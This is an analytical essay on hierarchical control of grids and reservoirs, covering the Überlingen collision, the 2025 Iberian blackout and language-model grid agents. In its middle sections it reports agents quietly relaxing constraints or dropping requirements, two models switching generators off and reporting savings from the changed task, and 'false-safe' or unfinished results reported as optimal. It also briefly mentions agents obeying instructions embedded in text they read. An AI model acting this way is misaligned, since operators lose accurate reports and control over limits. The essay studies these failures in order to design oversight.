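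Small language models produce plans of this kind when they work without a solver. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) asked models with 8 to 32 billion parameters for the cheapest safe generator settings on standard test grids. On a 14-node grid, one 8-billion-parameter model kept every generator within its limits and 98.7% of the nodes within their voltage limits. But the power flowing into a node must equal the power flowing out, and the model's answers met that condition at only 7.5% of the nodes. A check of the limits alone would have passed nearly all of the model's output. The models tested are far weaker than today's best, and most grid agents leave the arithmetic to a solver.

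A stale plan arrives on time but goes out of date while the fast layer is still following it, unlike the stale command described earlier, which reaches the equipment too late.

Controllers with different objectives can conflict even when all of them have current and accurate information. In Spain in April 2025, for instance, measures that damped oscillations also raised the voltage. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated distribution network with two diesel generators and two batteries, in which one language-model agent minimised cost and another kept energy in reserve. At seven in the evening, the cost agent's best plan was to run the diesels at their full 600 kilowatts and discharge the batteries at 337.5 kilowatts. The reserve agent's best plan was to switch the diesels off and charge the batteries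 at the same rate. If both agents could write set points directly, the batteries would follow whichever command came last and could swing by 675 kilowatts each time the command changed.

### Why designers keep the layers far apart in speed

Engineers who design each layer separately assume that the loop below has settled and that the set point from above stays constant. This works only if the planner acts much more slowly than the loop it commands.

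Suppose the reservoir's level controller closes 20% of the gap between the level y and the set point r at each step, and a step lasts five minutes:

y[k+1] = y[k] + 0.2 (r[k] − y[k])

Simple controllers often settle slightly off their set point, so a planner above trims the set point to bring the level to a target T. It shifts the set point by half the error it sees, and its reading is d steps old:

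r[k+1] = r[k] + 0.5 (T − y[k−d])

Each layer passes when tested separately. The level controller brings the level smoothly to a fixed set point. If the level followed the set point instantly, the planner would reach the target even with readings two steps old.

The layers are unstable together when d = 2. If operators raise the target by 10 centimetres, the level responds slowly and the planner keeps detecting an error. By step 8, the planner has raised the set point by 31 centimetres. The level peaks 14 centimetres too high at step 12 and is 19 centimetres too low at step 23, and the swings keep growing. With d = 1, each swing is only about 4% smaller than the last.

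To find the limit, measure y and r from the target, so that T = 0, and try solutions in which both change by a factor z at each step. The two equations become

(z − 0.8) Y = 0.2 R

(z − 1) R = −0.5 z^(−d) Y

where Y and R are the sizes of the two swings. Combining them gives

(z − 1)(z − 0.8) = −0.1 z^(−d)

The error dies out if every z that solves this has a size below 1. Without delay the size is 0.95, so the pair is stable. At the limit, one solution has a size of exactly 1 and can be written e^(iω), an oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks. The two sides must then match in size:

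|e^(iω) − 1| × |e^(iω) − 0.8| = 0.1

This holds at ω = 0.30 radians (17.2 degrees) per step, or one oscillation every 21 steps. The two sides must also match in angle. The left side is at 161 degrees, and the right side is at 180 degrees less 17.2 degrees for each step of delay. The angles therefore match when the delay subtracts 19 degrees, which takes 19/17.2 = 1.1 steps. The pair's delay margin is thus 1.1 steps, which allows a delay of one step but not two.

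If the planner corrects only 10% of the error it sees, the 0.1 on the right becomes 0.02. The critical oscillation slows to 5.3 degrees per step and leaves 62 degrees for the delay, so the limit is 11.7 steps. The table compares the longest delay, in whole steps, at which the pair is stable with the delay a designer would calculate by assuming that the fast loop has already settled.

| Planner corrects | Limit if the fast loop had settled | True limit |
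|---|---|---|
| 50% of the error | 2 steps | 1 step |
| 10% | 15 steps | 11 steps |
| 2% | 78 steps | 73 steps |

The level controller needs about five steps to close most of a gap. A planner that corrects half the error at each step works on a timescale of two steps, which is faster than the loop it commands, and the designer's shortcut then gives a limit twice the true one. If the planner corrects 2% of the error at each step, its timescale is 50 steps and the shortcut is only 7% off.

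A slow planner takes longer to correct errors. With readings two steps old, the 10% planner takes 18 steps, or an hour and a half, to raise the level to the new target, but then overshoots it by less than 2 centimetres. The 50% planner reaches the target in half an hour but never settles. An AI layer that replaces a person who changed set points twice a day is likely to operate closer to the speed of the control loops below it, so engineers should first measure how long those loops take to settle.

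### Überlingen, July 2002

The standard case of unclear authority comes from aviation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were converging at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. An air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works without ground equipment. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units issue coordinated instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller acted as the planning layer and TCAS as the fast layer.

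BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, gives the sequence to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
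| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board die |

The controller's order to descend might have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS order to climb might have prevented it if the Tupolev had complied. The danger arose because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS order to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

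The Tupolev crew's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but the operator's rules also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order. The international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. BFU concluded that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, so they probably followed the controller because his order came seven seconds earlier.

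The controller also had no feedback from the fast layer, because TCAS sent its orders only to the cockpits. He learned of them only if a crew reported them by radio. The Boeing's crew reported its order 23 seconds after receiving it, but the message overlapped with other transmissions. Meanwhile, he had told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was approaching from the left.

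Much else had gone wrong that night. One controller was working at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the visual collision warning on the working controller's radar screen and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone. A clear rule of priority could still have prevented the collision, because TCAS was working in both aircraft.

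### When a language-model agent makes the plan

A conventional planning layer, such as a dispatch program, has an objective and limits that engineers set in advance, and reviewers can test it before anyone relies on it. A language-model agent can receive a goal, such as "relieve the overload in the north by noon", and decide for itself which problem to solve.

*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out what this change means for an energy system. In its framework, the agent accepts a goal, gathers information, sets up an optimisation problem, runs solvers and simulators, carries out the result, delegates work to others and remembers what happened. It does this over minutes to days. The framework excludes the agent from protection and the first response to frequency changes, where behaviour has to be predictable. The agent therefore sits above the dispatch program and calls it as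 a tool.

Existing rules of authority do not fit an AI agent well. Under these rules, grid operators authorise actions, such as an order, a switching step or a new setting. The agent has a goal, which it can reach through many actions that nobody listed beforehand.

Zhang and colleagues derive eight ways this can fail. Five concern what the agent reads, uses and learns. It may gather data across a security boundary, treat text it reads as a command, trust a simulator that is too crude, turn remembered habits into unapproved practice, or use autonomy in rare conditions that it earned in ordinary ones. The other three can create conflicts with the layers below. The agent may relax a constraint, plan a safe end state that requires an unsafe step, or commit the same reserve twice. The researchers present all eight as "falsifiable predictions" because such agents have so far run in closed loop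 only on simulators. Several experiments with language-model agents bear on the last three.

### Relaxing a constraint to escape infeasibility

Suppose meeting tomorrow's demand would put 104 megawatts on a line with a limit of 100. The solver finds that no feasible plan exists. The agent raises the limit to 105 in its copy of the problem, and the solver returns a plan. A check then finds no violation, because it compares 104 with 105. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is harder to detect than a bad action by an RL policy, which cannot rewrite the limit that the check uses.

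A check with its own copy of the limit would catch this example, but not necessarily an agent that drops the N−1 rule, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any single line or generator. Every flow then stays within its limit and every command looks acceptable, so the missing safety margin shows only when a line fails.

Human dispatchers also relax limits, for instance by letting a line run above its normal rating for a short time, but they have the authority to do so and are accountable for the decision. The agent in the example relaxed limits without that authority.

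The tools for such a relaxation already exist. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (Konjicija and Peleš, 2026) describes an agent that runs grid studies on working copies of a network file. The agent is permitted to change voltage limits and line ratings. The software then checks for violations against the edited limits, by design, so that its reports match the case under study. This is sensible for a planner studying the effect of a line with a higher rating. If the software sent its results to a live grid, the check would have the same flaw as the one in the 104-megawatt example.

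The researchers also asked four models to cut costs by adjusting generator outputs on a grid where those outputs were already at their cheapest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 found no saving and reported that. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched generators off instead and reported savings of 37% and 35%, which came from the test grid's large amount of spare running capacity. The two models changed the task without relaxing a limit, but an operator who read only the reported saving could make the same mistake about what was given up to achieve it.

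Agents in other fields have dropped actual requirements. In a school-timetabling test in *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a simulated user wanted one school to start at 9:30. An agent that could rewrite the optimisation model suggested leaving some schools unscheduled, then wrote code exempting one school from the rule that every school must have a start time. Another agent, restricted to fixed tools, could not break the rule when given the same request.

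*COOPA* (2026) reports a milder case from engineering design. An agent added two bounds of its own to a problem, found that no solution met them, and removed them, but kept all ten safety constraints. The result was safe, but the agent had solved a narrower problem, because it now minimised weight alone instead of balancing it against two other goals.

These cases make the prediction plausible because they show agents changing problems that they cannot solve as given. What the agents change depends heavily on what their tools allow. None of the cases shows an agent relaxing a safety limit on a grid without telling anyone, so how often that would happen is unknown. Some researchers are deliberately giving language models the ability to relax constraints. In *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), a language model ranks the constraints by importance and sets how far the solver may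 violate each one.

### A safe end state with an unsafe step on the way

Three identical lines, each with a limit of 80 megawatts, share a load of 150, so each carries 50. An agent plans to open the first line, open the second, and move 80 megawatts to another route. At the end, the remaining line carries 70 megawatts, which is within its limit.

Each of the three commands passes when checked separately against the grid's current state. Opening either the first or the second line alone puts 75 megawatts on each of the two remaining lines, and moving 80 megawatts away only reduces the load. The end state also passes. But when both lines are open and the power has not yet moved, the last line carries 150 megawatts, nearly twice its limit. Moving the power before opening the lines would have been safe.

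*TwinGridShield* (2026) notes that a grid agent's command can have the correct format and still cut off part of the network or overload a line, and it proposes a safety filter that accounts for the consequences of commands. A filter would have to simulate the three commands in sequence to catch the overload in this example. On some grids, though, reordering the commands is not enough to prevent an overload.

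Morsy, Stiasny and colleagues (2026), in *Network Topology Reconfiguration*, show this on a standard five-node grid. An optimiser finds a cheaper operating point with a different switch layout and different generator outputs. Changing the outputs first loads one line to 112% of its limit, and changing the switches first loads another to 105%. A filter that checks each step would correctly refuse both changes, and the grid would stay at its original operating point. The safe route is to move the generators to an intermediate setting that suits both layouts, change the switches, and then move the generators to their final outputs. In other cases no such setting exists, and the route has to pass through a third layout. Some targets may be impossible to reach.

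The hazard that Zhang and colleagues predict is therefore real, but it is not specific to language models. The plan on the five-node grid came from an ordinary optimiser. Zhang and colleagues claim that the hazard does not arise under RL, but Morsy and colleagues note that existing RL methods for switching grids do not guarantee safe intermediate states. A language-model agent might make the problem more common by turning more end states into switching orders, a job that experienced dispatchers do today.

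### One reserve promised twice

Two agents can promise the same battery capacity to different buyers. Suppose one agent promises a battery's full 10 megawatts to the grid operator as reserve for a sudden fault. Another agent, working for a company that manages small batteries, promises the same 10 megawatts to the local network for the evening peak. Each promise passes a separate check because the battery can deliver 10 megawatts. Together the agents have promised 20 megawatts, but the shortage appears only when both buyers call on the battery at once. Zhang and colleagues expect such double promises when agents delegate to other agents during operation, because no single party then has the full list of commitments.

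The closest experiment tests overuse of a shared reserve but does not involve promises. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of four electricity users. Each user had a private battery and could also draw on the shared reserve, which refilled fastest when moderately full and more slowly when nearly empty. The copies were told to keep their own power on, and they could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals.

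When total demand was no higher than the store's fastest refill rate, all three model families preserved the store. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents requested an average of 1.21 times the rate over the first 12 rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the store had fallen below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents then had less power for the rest of the run, although a calculation showed that more patient use would have sustained the store.

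Each request was reasonable for a user who needed power that night, and the harm came from their total, so checking requests one at a time would have found nothing wrong. The experiment supports the general mechanism behind the prediction, but the agents had no way to coordinate and no instruction to protect the store, and two of the three models were small versions (GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite). It also doesn't show how often agents with a shared register of commitments would promise the same battery twice.

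### Reporting upward when a plan cannot work

The most direct remedy for an impossible plan is for the lower layer to report that it cannot carry the plan out. During the evening pumping ban, for example, the town will draw 1,300 cubic metres between five and nine, so the tank needs at least 4.3 metres at five to stay above 3. Raising the level from 4 metres to 4.3 takes 50 minutes with a surplus of 100 litres a second. The AI controller therefore has to start filling by ten past four, or alert the scheduler by then that the plan will fail.

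To work this out, the controller needs a forecast of the evening's demand, which it did not have before. Adding this forecast makes the fast layer more complicated, and if the forecast were too pessimistic, the controller would reject plans that would have worked.

Reporting back also takes computing time. Morsy and colleagues use a planner with simplified physics to propose a series of steps and a detailed simulation to check every state along the way. If a switch layout fails the check, the planner rules it out and solves the problem again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The extra computation can be worthwhile, since on test grids of up to 1,354 nodes the resulting plans cut operating costs by as much as 18.4% compared with leaving the switches alone.

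When the planner is a language model, a report of infeasibility can trigger the problem. *ORPilot* (2026) describes an agent that receives the solver's message along with a prompt to revise the optimization model and try again. Revising helps if the agent wrote the model incorrectly. But if the limits contradict one another, revising the model can only hide the contradiction, so the agent should stop and report it. The paper proposes a classifier to separate the two cases.

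The report also has to be true. A solver can find the best plan, prove that none exists, or fail to finish. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) says the most damaging error is for an agent to report an unfinished calculation as an optimal plan. Agents can also miss problems because they don't look for them. Konjicija and Peleš asked four models to find the most critical single-line failures on a 200-node grid. All four found the most expensive failure, but none found both of the failures that left the grid with no workable plan, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found neither.

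*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that an unsafe grid is secure. It scores agents with checks that they can neither see nor change. A live system could apply the same principle by taking the solver's status and the grid's limits directly from their sources. Operators would then have to keep a second set of limits up to date.

### Expiry dates on plans

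A plan can have an expiry time, after which the fast layer must stop following it. Suppose the reservoir's plan expires after six hours and the default level is 4.5 metres. If the scheduler crashes at noon, the AI controller follows the old plan until 6 p.m. at the latest and then holds the default level.

The default has to be safe for as long as the outage lasts, which usually makes it expensive. Holding 4.5 metres, for example, means pumping at peak prices. A short expiry time makes the plant pay this cost even during brief scheduler outages, but a longer one gives conditions more time to change before the default takes effect.

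*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) offers a more flexible version for robots and vehicles. A module between the planner and the low-level controller checks each new plan together with a switch to a backup manoeuvre. The new combination replaces the current one only if it is safe for all future time; otherwise the controller keeps the last combination that passed. The system then always has a safe way to continue, provided that it started with one and that the model used in the check is right. If demand has changed in a way the model leaves out, a plan that passed the check may still be out of date.

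### One owner for each actuator

The simplest way to prevent two control layers from sending a pump conflicting commands is to let only one program command each actuator. But if a battery is assigned to the cost program, the reserve program can't use it, even on nights when it could have served both.

Poudel and colleagues keep a single point of command without this restriction. Each agent sends its proposed set points to one place, where the final values are chosen before anything reaches the equipment. The researchers compared three ways of choosing these values: direct negotiation between the two agents, a language model as mediator, and a fixed formula that gives more weight to an agent that compromises.

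Over 20 trials, all three methods did better on average than splitting the difference. On a scale where 1 is an agent's ideal result, splitting the difference scored 0.5 for both agents. Direct negotiation scored 0.67 for the cost agent and 0.60 for the reserve agent, but its results varied more between trials than those of the other methods.

Negotiation also takes time. In the trials described in detail, the two agents agreed after five rounds when they negotiated directly and after nine through the mediator. With the fixed formula, they had not agreed after ten rounds, because one kept proposing to discharge the batteries and the other to charge them, so the software imposed a weighted average. A call to a language model took 20 to 30 seconds in Konjicija and Peleš's system, and at that speed nine rounds would take at least three minutes. That is acceptable for planning the next hour but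 far too slow for responding to a fault. The single point of command can also fail, and every program then loses access to the equipment.

Zhang and colleagues propose a ledger for promised reserves in which each commitment refers to a specific physical quantity that nobody else can claim. This would prevent the double sale of the 10-megawatt battery. However, every party would have to register its commitments in the same ledger, including competitors who would rather keep them private. Owners could also no longer earn twice from a battery on the assumption that both buyers will rarely need it at the same time.

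### Fixed priority

After the Überlingen collision, BFU recommended that pilots should follow a TCAS order whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They should never manoeuvre against the order. The rule works because the two aircraft receive complementary orders, so each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying. BFU also recommended sending TCAS orders to the controller's screen automatically.

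The layer with priority can override other important instructions and rules. A crew that obeys TCAS may have to leave the altitude the controller assigned and ignore the usual right-of-way rules, as FlightGlobal reports from the investigation. The controller must then manage traffic around an aircraft that is no longer following the plan. Still, TCAS orders do not override everything. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol said that they come before everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground.

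At the reservoir, the float switch has priority over the AI controller, the scheduler and the operators. If the switch sticks during a fire, it will stop a pump that is still needed. Most operators accept this because overflows are more likely than a stuck switch during a fire, but they have to compare the risks in advance for each pair of layers.

An agent that can rewrite constraints also needs a rule about who may change a limit. Zhang and colleagues propose that operators authorise, before the agent starts, the kinds of problem it may pose, the constraints it may relax and how far, the path the system may take, and the amount of reserve it may commit. A separate module would then veto any problem outside those bounds before it reaches a solver. They report no trial of this design. Its main difficulty is that operators must list the permitted relaxations before the emergency that calls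 for one. A short list will often force the agent to stop and wait for a dispatcher, while a long one may permit a relaxation that is safe in most conditions but dangerous in rare ones.

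## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 as a test case

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. No investigator has named an AI controller as a cause. The blackout is still a good test of the three failure modes because a panel of 49 European experts documented its control failures in detail, with some timed to the second.

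The panel published its findings in March 2026 through ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, including Red Eléctrica in Spain. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that the blackout had no single cause but resulted from a combination of several weaknesses.

### Voltage, reactive power and shunt reactors

A grid has to hold its voltage steady as well as its frequency. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV), and the actual voltage depends largely on reactive power. This is the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between equipment and its electric and magnetic fields without doing work for customers. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

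A power line does both:

reactive power supplied = B V² − 3 X I²

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. For a 400-kV line about 100 kilometres long, the first term is 64 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and X is 30 ohms. At 1,000 amperes, the second term is 90 Mvar, so the line absorbs 26 Mvar. At 500 amperes, the second term is only 22.5 Mvar, so the line supplies about 42 Mvar. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that this often happens on sunny days, when solar panels meet much of the demand locally.

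A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power. A typical one on the Spanish grid absorbs 150 Mvar, and operators can only connect or disconnect it as a whole.

### From the first oscillation to the collapse

Spain was exporting about 5 gigawatts that morning, and its grid voltage had been varying more than usual since about nine o'clock, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Shortly after noon, power began to surge back and forth across the grid. The panel traced the first oscillation to electronics connecting generators to the grid in one part of southern Spain. The second followed a known pattern in which large regions of the European grid swing against each other.

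The Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations with an agreed procedure, cutting exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. The oscillations died down, but these measures also reduced the current on many lines, which raised the voltage. By 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kV, within the permitted range.

Then the voltage began to climb. Within a minute, large renewable plants reduced output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller wind and solar units cut or lost another 208 megawatts. Local networks drew about 317 megawatts more from the main grid, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off automatically.

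| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | First oscillation, at 0.63 cycles per second |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | Second oscillation, at 0.2 cycles per second |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
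| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are all disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects and the grid collapses |

The three losses removed 2,010 megawatts of generation in 20 seconds. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage further and helped trigger the next. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

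Parts of this sequence are uncertain because some plant owners had no fault records and some clocks were too inaccurate to establish the order of events, according to passages of the report quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026).

### Delay: the reactors that stayed disconnected

At 12:32, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Red Eléctrica's staff switched the reactors by hand. Connecting them had helped to steady the voltage earlier, but staff had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. To reconnect one, somebody had to notice that the voltage was rising, choose a reactor and switch it in. The voltage began to rise 57 seconds before the first loss of generation. The second loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third a second later.

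At 12:26, Red Eléctrica had also asked a gas-fired plant in the south to start, but the plant needed about an hour and a half.

Rapid swings also cause trouble for slower automatic equipment, such as transformers that regulate voltage by moving a mechanical switch between positions. Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, warns in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that fast changes can temporarily leave the switch in a position that makes the voltage worse.

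Even the European scale for classifying grid incidents is designed for slower events, counting high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. According to a section of the final report reproduced on the blog gruizlegal (2026), Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. That was too short to count as a violation, but the high voltage helped to disconnect generators and black out two countries.

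### Misreading: missing reserves and invisible solar panels

A control room needs to know how much more reactive power its generators can absorb. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found repeated mismatches between what Red Eléctrica expected from some plants and what they delivered, both on 28 April and on earlier days. The panel recommended that operators be able to see their remaining margins in real time. This is indirect evidence that staff had no dependable figure for the gap that day.

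The evidence on small generators is much clearer. Beatriz Corredor, who chairs Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, told Spain's lower house of parliament (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026) that the operator could not observe small rooftop installations. Together these have a capacity of about 9 gigawatts, more than all of Spain's nuclear plants. The operator also could not see inside the local networks or the shared lines that connect groups of renewable plants to the grid.

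When a rooftop panel switches off, the house draws its power from the grid instead. An operator who sees only the total flow cannot tell this from a household turning on an oven. The difference matters because many panels switching off at high voltage is a sign that other equipment may soon switch off too.

Otero Gabirondo, an MP from the Basque party EH Bildu, argued at the same inquiry that the control room was working on the wrong problem. In a leaked recording, staff of Red Eléctrica and the power company Iberdrola are still arranging to start a gas plant when the grid goes down. Corredor told the Congress of Deputies that the earlier request, at 12:26, was made because the oscillations put the Almaraz power station at risk, and that the leaked calls were a biased selection. Her answer suggests that the operators were more worried about the oscillations than about the voltage.

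### Layer conflict: power factor, schedules and protection

Most renewable plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules required. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output P:

reactive power absorbed = P tan φ

The angle φ is constant. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, tan φ is about 0.2, so a plant absorbs 0.2 Mvar for each megawatt it produces. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, the grid loses 100 Mvar of absorption, which is two-thirds of what a typical shunt reactor absorbs. The voltage then rises even though each plant is following its rule exactly.

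Market schedules determine when output changes, and traders set them in response to prices, without considering voltage. Solar and battery plants can jump to a new scheduled output within seconds. According to the regulator, CNMC, Red Eléctrica reported that these jumps had grown since quarter-hour trading began in the intraday market in March 2025.

Protection settings added a third conflict. Spain allowed its 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected below the required level, and others did so without the required time delay. A rough rule shows how little room this left:

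voltage rise ≈ V × (reactive absorption lost) / S

S is the short-circuit capacity, a measure of how firmly the grid holds its voltage at that point. If S is 10,000 megavolt-amperes, losing 125 Mvar raises the voltage by 5 kV, the full gap between 435 and 440 kV. At 0.2 Mvar per megawatt, losing 625 megawatts would be enough to cause that rise, and more than that disconnected near Badajoz.

The measures against the oscillations also belong here, since they solved one problem by worsening another.

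### Findings that resist the sorting

Several large conventional plants absorbed too little reactive power. The rules required them to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, but the plants that fell short faced no financial penalty. This could happen without delay, misreading or conflict between control layers. It looks more like the wrong objective described earlier, in which a controller does what its rewards encourage.

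The 435-kV limit is another poor fit, because better-coordinated controllers would still have obeyed it. The slow change of rules is also a poor fit. Red Eléctrica proposed new voltage-control rules in 2021, and CNMC approved a revision in June 2025, after the blackout. CNMC says that European law required it to consider a market-based service first, and that it ran pilot projects to do so.

Other findings fit two categories. The reactors were slow to reconnect, which is a delay, but they had been disconnected partly because of the oscillations, which suggests a conflict between two goals. Some small plants disconnected for unknown reasons, so their disconnections can't be classified.

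### Would faster automation have prevented it?

An engineer quoted by Science Media Centre España considered manual switching too slow for events this fast. The panel's simulations also showed that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. This finding directly supports larger margins but only indirectly supports faster switching, although connecting the idle reactors quickly would have been one way to provide that extra margin.

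*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) tests speed more directly. Its method calculates whether the next event could push the voltage past a relay's setting before other controls respond. On four standard test grids, whenever a fast reactive power action was feasible according to the method, it prevented further disconnections within the relay's time window. The researchers report this result for the test grids but not for the 2,000-node model they built to reproduce the Iberian mechanism.

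A fast automatic switch would also have needed the right trigger voltage. Corredor testified that the voltage stayed within the legal range until 12:32:57, so a switch set to 435 kV would have done nothing before the first loss and would then have had 19 seconds before the second. A 420 kV trigger would have left more time. But the voltage rose and fell every few seconds during the oscillations, so a switch that reacted instantly might have connected and disconnected reactors repeatedly. Engineers would have had to add enough delay for it to ignore the swings.

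Faster switching would probably have helped, and combined with a lower trigger it might have been enough. The published evidence does not show that faster switching alone would have worked.

### Would more automation have spread it?

The last 27 seconds also give some support to the opposite conclusion, because people had almost no time to act and the failure spread through automatic equipment. Relays disconnected plants, fixed power-factor settings removed reactive power absorption, and the direct-current line kept transferring power at its fixed setting.

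Automatic load shedding disconnects blocks of customers when frequency falls, so that demand matches the remaining generation. The panel confirmed that it worked as designed in both countries, but it could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was high voltage. Frequency fell only after the generators had disconnected. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, because it reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power. According to the panel's simulations, more inertia, the stored energy that slows a fall in frequency, would not have kept Spain synchronised with the European grid either.

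Still, this shows the danger of automation built for a different emergency, not of automation in general. Renewable plants can automatically adjust their reactive power to oppose a change in voltage, which would have worked against the cascade. As UKERC points out, Spain had not required them to do this.

An AI controller in charge of the reactors would have needed the same margins, measurements and trigger levels. It would also have had no example to learn from, because Europe had never had an overvoltage blackout. But there were warnings. Marina Serrano, president of the power companies' association AELEC, told the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) that overvoltage disconnections had risen 4.5-fold between 2021 and 2023. Some plants that disconnected on 22 April disconnected again in the first seconds of the blackout.

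### The recommendations and the first changes

The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors, voltage control by renewable plants wherever possible, and a normal upper limit of 420 kV. It also asked operators to check protection settings, smooth out sudden changes in output and redesign emergency plans to deal with fast voltage changes. The recommendations are voluntary.

Corredor said that operators across Europe switch the reactors by hand and that studies of automatic operation are still under way. Spain has moved faster on plant schedules. After rapid voltage swings returned in September 2025, CNMC approved temporary rules that made more plants change their output gradually. Companies objected to the cost and questioned whether some of the proposed measures were proportionate.

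### Who was responsible

Red Eléctrica blames the generators. Corredor testified that as many as nine plants disconnected while the voltage was within range, and that many conventional plants did not control it as required. She said the blackout would not have happened if they had complied, and that having one more plant on the system would not have prevented it. In a statement on the first anniversary, Red Eléctrica (2026) said that it "did not fail".

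The generating companies blame the operator's planning. Serrano told the Congreso de los Diputados that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the lowest amount of conventional generation of the year. The operator had decided that it needed ten conventional plants, but when one in the south became unavailable, it did not replace it, although others were available. She added that up to 18 reactors were still available in the south just before the collapse, and that the operator's own switching had raised the voltage.

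These explanations are largely compatible. The grid lacked effective reactive power, which could have come from plants meeting their obligations, an extra plant or the idle reactors. A Spanish government inquiry in June 2025 blamed both conventional plants and the operator's planning, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The European panel declined to assign liability. Its members included staff of Red Eléctrica and CNMC, but experts from two unaffected grid operators led it.

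CNMC concluded in March 2026 that the system had the rules and tools to guarantee supply at the time of the blackout. In April it opened one case against Red Eléctrica and 19 against power plants, according to Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026), and by mid-May there were 65 cases. CNMC (2026) cites signs of prolonged breaches but stresses that the cases do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies. Red Eléctrica (2026) denies any breach, says the accusations are too vague to answer, and alleges that the regulator has a conflict of interest.

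CNMC called the restoration of power "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process beforehand, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*.

The first proposed fines, reported in December 2026, are for minor breaches and cannot exceed €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Three companies, including Redeia and Iberdrola, face cases that the regulator, CNMC, classified as very serious when it opened them, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

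## Human supervision and its limits

People were supervising the Spanish grid on the day of the blackout, and the reactors that could have lowered the voltage had to be switched by hand. Human supervision is also a legal requirement for many AI controllers. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk AI, which includes safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The paper adds that such rules rarely give operational detail, and "oversight" can mean several different jobs.

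### Four roles and their time scales

| Role | At the reservoir | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | An operator accepts or rejects every new pumping rate | Decisions that are few and can wait minutes or hours |
| Watching and intervening | An operator follows the level and overrides the AI controller if something looks wrong | Problems that take at least several minutes to become dangerous |
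| Setting limits in advance | Engineers fix the 3 to 5 metre band before the AI controller starts | Any speed, because people do the work beforehand |
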